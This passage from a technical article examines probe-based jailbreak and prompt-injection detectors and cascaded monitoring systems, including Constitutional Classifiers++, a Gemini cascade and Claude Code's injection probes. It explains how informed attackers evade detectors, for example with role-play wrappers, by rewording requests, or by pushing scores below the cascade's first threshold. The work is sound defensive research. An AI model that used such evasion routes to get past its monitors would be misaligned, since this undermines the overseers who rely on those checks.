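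Adding text before a request or rewording it can change those token scores. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test an attacker who rewrites the request. On RWKV-6, another model in their study, a well-known role-play wrapper that requires no knowledge of the detector cut detection from 100% to 0%. The 1% false-positive rate is also specific to the harmless prompts used to set it. On a difficult set from OR-Bench, the detector flagged 21% of the prompts.

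The results also differed between models. When the complete system flags a prompt, it pushes the model's hidden states towards refusal. On Mistral-7B, attacks designed without knowledge of this system succeeded 3.7% of the time, and attacks designed against it succeeded 15.3% of the time, according to the judge model that the researchers trust more. Without any defence, the uninformed attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time, so an informed attacker removed most of the protection. In a similar test on Falcon-Mamba, the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts and 1% succeeded.

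### Tests too small to settle anything

In Thapliyal's first test, the detector caught all 20 harmful prompts even though the attacker could change the detector's input vectors directly, within a small limit. With only 20 prompts, this result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 83%. The bigger problem is that the attack barely changed the scores. It lowered the average from 3.681 to 3.675, when it had to fall below 0 to escape detection, so testing 2,000 prompts with the same limit would have produced the same result.

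Thapliyal then let the attacker change the words of 30 plain requests. An attacker with only query access got 28 past the detector, and one with full access got all 30 past it. Requests inside jailbreak templates never evaded it. Thapliyal suggests this is because a template spreads the harmful signal over many tokens. However, the attacks also stopped after a small, fixed number of steps, and that limit would matter more in a longer prompt. Running the attacks for longer would help separate these explanations.

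Even these results are too favourable to the detector because they use its default threshold of 0. At that threshold, it flagged 55.7% of difficult harmless prompts, too many for use in a product. Raising the threshold to 2.46 cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of unmodified attacks. But an attacker would then only have to lower a typical score from about 3.7 to 2.46, rather than to 0, and might be able to evade detection with template-wrapped prompts too.

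A mathematical guarantee could avoid the problem of weak attacks, because it covers every change up to a given size. Thapliyal proves one for a much simpler classifier of toxic comments. Suppose an attacker can change each number in a token's vector by at most $\delta$. Each new token adds at most $b\delta$ to the uncertainty in the classifier's internal state, and the uncertainty left from earlier tokens shrinks by a factor of at most $a$. If $a$ is below 1, the total can never exceed

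$$\frac{b\,\delta}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.999$, as in the trained classifier, this limit is $1{,}000\,b\delta$, so the verdict is guaranteed only for tiny changes. The guarantee covered 59% of correctly classified comments at $\delta = 0.0001$ and 26% at $\delta = 0.001$. The smaller value is well below the average difference between the vectors of a word and its misspelling, so the guarantee doesn't even cover ordinary typing errors. It also doesn't apply to the jailbreak detector.

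Coding errors can also invalidate a robustness result. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) proposed a probe that reads the model's hidden states as it begins to answer, and reported the probe's performance against informed attackers on two models. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper explaining that errors in the evaluation code left its experimental results unsupported. The figures are therefore not evidence for or against the probe's robustness.

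Mitra's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on the experiments, is that a detector that accepts any input whose hidden state at one layer resembles a harmless reference can't catch an attack designed to produce such a state. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how easily an attacker can find an input that produces such a state and still makes the model misbehave.

### What a robustness claim should state

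Carlini and Wagner asked designers to test their detectors against strong attacks with full access, use more than one dataset, report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and publish their code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not published theirs.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knew, and how many attempts were allowed | Queries alone were enough to defeat the token-vector detector on most plain requests |
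| The threshold, and the false-positive rate on realistic harmless prompts | Changing only the threshold took the averaging detector from 0% to 100% |
| Which parts of the input the attacker could change | Adding text after a request is a much weaker test than rewording it |
| How many attacks the test used, and how many still worked on the model | An input that evades the detector but no longer gets a harmful answer is not a successful attack |
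| Evidence that the attack was strong, such as results with more time or queries | An attack on the uncertainty score failed 60% of the time until its designers improved it |
| Results for every detector in the system, attacked together | An attack aimed at one probe says little about the protection from two detectors |

A good claim might read like this invented example: "We set the threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 recent user prompts. The detector then caught 310 of 500 attacks (62%) by testers who had all the weights and could reword the whole request. All 500 attacks got a harmful answer when the detector was off. Giving the testers twice as much time reduced the share caught to 60%."

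## Using the detector as a first filter

At a strict threshold, internal detectors miss too many attacks to be used alone, and a language model that classifies text takes too much compute to run on every prompt. A cascade combines the two by screening every prompt with the detector, which adds almost no compute, and sending only doubtful cases to the slower language model.

### Pass, escalate or block

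A cascade with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, sorts prompts by the detector's score $s$:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{escalate to the full check} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose 100,000 prompts arrive, of which 100 are attacks. The detector is a probe that costs a thousandth as much as the full check. The full check catches 80% of the attacks it sees and flags 1% of the harmless prompts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. These are invented results:

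| | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the probe | 94,900 | 15 |
| Blocked by the probe | 10 | 20 |
| Escalated, then allowed | 4,940 | 13 |
| Escalated, then blocked | 50 | 52 |

The cascade stops 72 attacks and blocks 60 harmless prompts. Running the full check on every prompt would stop 80 attacks but block 999 harmless prompts, because the detector would not have cleared the easy cases first.

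If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the probe and the full check, and $f$ is the share of prompts escalated, the average cost per prompt is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

Here $f$ is 5.1%, so the cascade costs about a nineteenth as much as a full check on every prompt.

The probe misses 15 of the 28 attacks that get through, so they never reach the full check. Even a perfect full check would therefore stop only 85 attacks, up from 72. Lowering $\tau_1$ would send more attacks to the full check. If the probe escalated 20,000 harmless prompts and missed only 5 attacks, the cascade would stop 80 attacks and block 210 harmless prompts, using about four times as much compute.

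An attacker can exploit this limit. If a new disguise gets 90 of the 100 attacks below $\tau_1$, the cascade can stop at most the other 10, however good the full check is.

### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

The cascade that Anthropic now uses goes back to a 2025 paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect requests about biological weapons. Running a separate classifier beside the protected model could add about 25% to its computing costs.

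They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe that took the highest moving average of its token scores did about as well as a separate classifier costing 2% as much as the protected model. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier did about as well as a separate one costing 25% as much. As the first stage of a cascade, either method cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. (The costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.)

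Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the two stages made unrelated mistakes, so the first stage removed many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections. The same effect cuts false alarms from 999 to 60 in the invented example.

The human-written attacks in these tests came from people who had been attacking other models and didn't know about the probes. The researchers warn that the improvement might not hold against an attacker who finds the first stage easier to fool.

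### A probe that reads every exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The 2025 probes read only the prompt. The new probe reads the hidden states of every layer at each token while the model writes its answer, so the system can stop an answer partway. Earlier filters examined prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past them with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

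Reading every layer still takes very little compute. The researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break the safeguards), a probe on all the layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

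When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the final score is −0.25. The system has no upper threshold, so it never blocks an exchange on the probe's score alone.

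Averaging two detectors' scores works best when they fail on different inputs. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because separate classifiers interpret the text from scratch, while the probe uses what the protected model has already computed to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the lower correlation but didn't test its cause.

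The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, or than the two separate classifiers did together. For each pair, the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, so these results are a little optimistic, although equal weights did nearly as well.

Karne's probes and text guards made almost unrelated mistakes, but combining them helped little. The benefit may therefore be smaller for softly worded requests than for the jailbreaks in this test. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

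### Checking the savings and the red-teaming

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system on live traffic in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a full check, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of those refusals may have been of real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

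The table compares this system with three earlier ones that Anthropic built. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
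| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is the difference between the last system and the most expensive one. About a factor of three comes from using a newer, more efficient classifier, which would have saved money even without a probe.

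The eightfold saving over the earlier cascade is a better measure of what the probe adds. The first classifier in that cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so an average exchange took 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute of a full check. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so an average exchange takes about 0.055 of a full check.

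The improvement in refusals is less clear. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first published system, but their later version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. These systems protected different models at different times, so small differences may not mean much.

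Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and could earn up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too little evidence to rank the systems. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers had also changed half of the questions and the rewards by then.

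Participants in the bounty programme had found no attacks on the earlier cascade that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe decided the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the rest. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%).

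The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the order could change with more data. The researchers also found the best share by comparing results on the test prompts, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

One version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, this implies that only about 2% of prompts went to Flash.

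Sending more than the best share of prompts to Flash made the error rise again. Flash raises more false alarms on harmless security questions, so escalating cases that the probe handles correctly can add mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive second stage, did worse than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of its reasoning.

The probe still has to flag the doubtful cases. Flash alone missed only 6% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, but the averaging probe misses nearly all such attacks. If that probe came first, most of them might never reach Flash.

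### Probes on what an agent reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool outputs for prompt injections before the coding agent reads them. If an output looks like an injection, the system adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The article doesn't explain how the probe works, but Anthropic uses "probe" elsewhere for detectors that read activations.

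With this response, the email containing the pancake recipe would still reach the assistant, which could summarise it and ignore the order. A false alarm does little harm, but the agent still reads the injection and may obey it.

A separate classifier checks the agent's actions in two stages. A quick filter looks at each action, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews only those the filter flags. The classifier reads text rather than hidden states, but its results show the tradeoffs of adding a second check.

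| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn a block, so it removes false alarms but also adds misses. The test had only 52 real unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

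In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured what the injection probes add in coding tasks. Attack software made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The software had learned from earlier models, so the test did not cover attackers who had adapted to the probes. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probe | With probe | Scenarios with a success, no probe | With probe |
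|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes cut successful attempts by about 70% on three models but had almost no effect on Mythos 5, where successes fell from about 36 to 33 in 8,000. Better training of the model made a larger difference, since Opus 5 without a probe resisted more attacks than Opus 4.8 with one. When the agent controlled a graphical interface, the probes reduced successful attempts in most cases but barely changed how many scenarios had at least one success. The results don't include how often the probes add warnings to harmless content.

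The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Other safeguards can run alongside the probes there, so the result can't be attributed to the probes alone. It is also consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

These probes now screen a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

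### Looking for a shift across many prompts

Someone searching for a jailbreak may send hundreds of variants that each look nearly normal. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) cites recent evidence that such repeated attacks evade even the strongest checks on single prompts. It proposes comparing a whole batch of prompts with a reference batch that contains no attacks. This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution.

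A simple version compares average scores. Suppose attacks make up a share $f$ of a batch of $n$ prompts, and score $d$ standard deviations above harmless prompts on average. If the reference is very large, the batch average rises by this many times its normal sampling variation:

$$z = f\,d\,\sqrt{n}$$

If $d$ is 1 and scores follow a bell curve, a single-prompt threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches only about 9% of the attacks. But in a batch of 10,000 prompts with 500 attacks, $z$ is 5, which would almost never happen by chance. Counting flags would also give some evidence of the attacks, because the total would rise from about 100 in a batch with no attacks to about 141.

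Rare attacks are much harder to find. With 10 attacks in 10,000 prompts, $z$ is only 0.1. At that rate, an operator would need 9 million prompts to reach a $z$ of 3. Grouping prompts by account could help a lot. If half of the 400 prompts from one account are attacks, $z$ is 10.

The proposed test searches hidden states for the features that differ most between the batches, so it also indicates what changed. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also found two nearly unrelated groups of jailbreaks, direct requests and requests wrapped in a larger setup. The same split appears in harmless prompts, so the features it finds may partly describe a prompt's form.

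A new product feature or the start of the school year could change what people ask, so a shift in traffic isn't proof of an attack. Because a batch test needs many prompts, the model will already have answered some of the attacks when the alarm goes off. The test is better suited to starting an investigation than to blocking a prompt.

### After launch

The second stage has no record of attacks that the first stage passes. To find them, an operator can send a random sample of passed prompts to the full check. In the example with 100,000 prompts, checking 1% of those passed would add 18% to the compute and find an attack about once in every 830,000 prompts. Sampling more heavily just below $\tau_1$ would probably find attacks faster, but it would miss those to which the probe gives very low scores.

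The share of traffic escalated is easier to monitor. If it doubles, most of the cost doubles too. A sudden drop after an update may mean the probe has stopped working.

A new model version needs a new probe, because the old probe's weights were fitted to another model's hidden states. The separate classifier can stay, but the thresholds and the weights that combine the two scores need checking again. Recomputing hidden states during training can speed up retraining. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this faster than storing and moving them, and they could train several versions of a probe at once.

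A new model may also come with new rules. With Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking them in compiled programs. Moving the detector's threshold can't separate the two, so a change like this needs new labels and retraining. The online commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic widened its cybersecurity safety margin for the more capable Fable 5.1.

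**New traffic** requires recalibration on recent prompts, as the tests with ToxicChat showed. Both thresholds need it, since $\tau_1$ largely determines the running cost and $\tau_2$ determines which prompts are blocked without a second check. A product feature that accepts much longer documents may also need a different probe.

When a new family of attacks gets through, the first step is to find out which stage missed it. If the attacks score below $\tau_1$, retraining the full check won't help, because they never reach it. For its cybersecurity cascade, Anthropic repeatedly adds attacks from automated red-teaming to the training data and gives extra weight to long agent tasks. Older attacks need retesting after each such change, as MTK's failed patch on Mistral showed.

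Bugs in the software around the classifiers can also let attacks through, even when the classifiers are sound. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found such bugs during development, and they recommend testing the system end to end in every environment where it runs.
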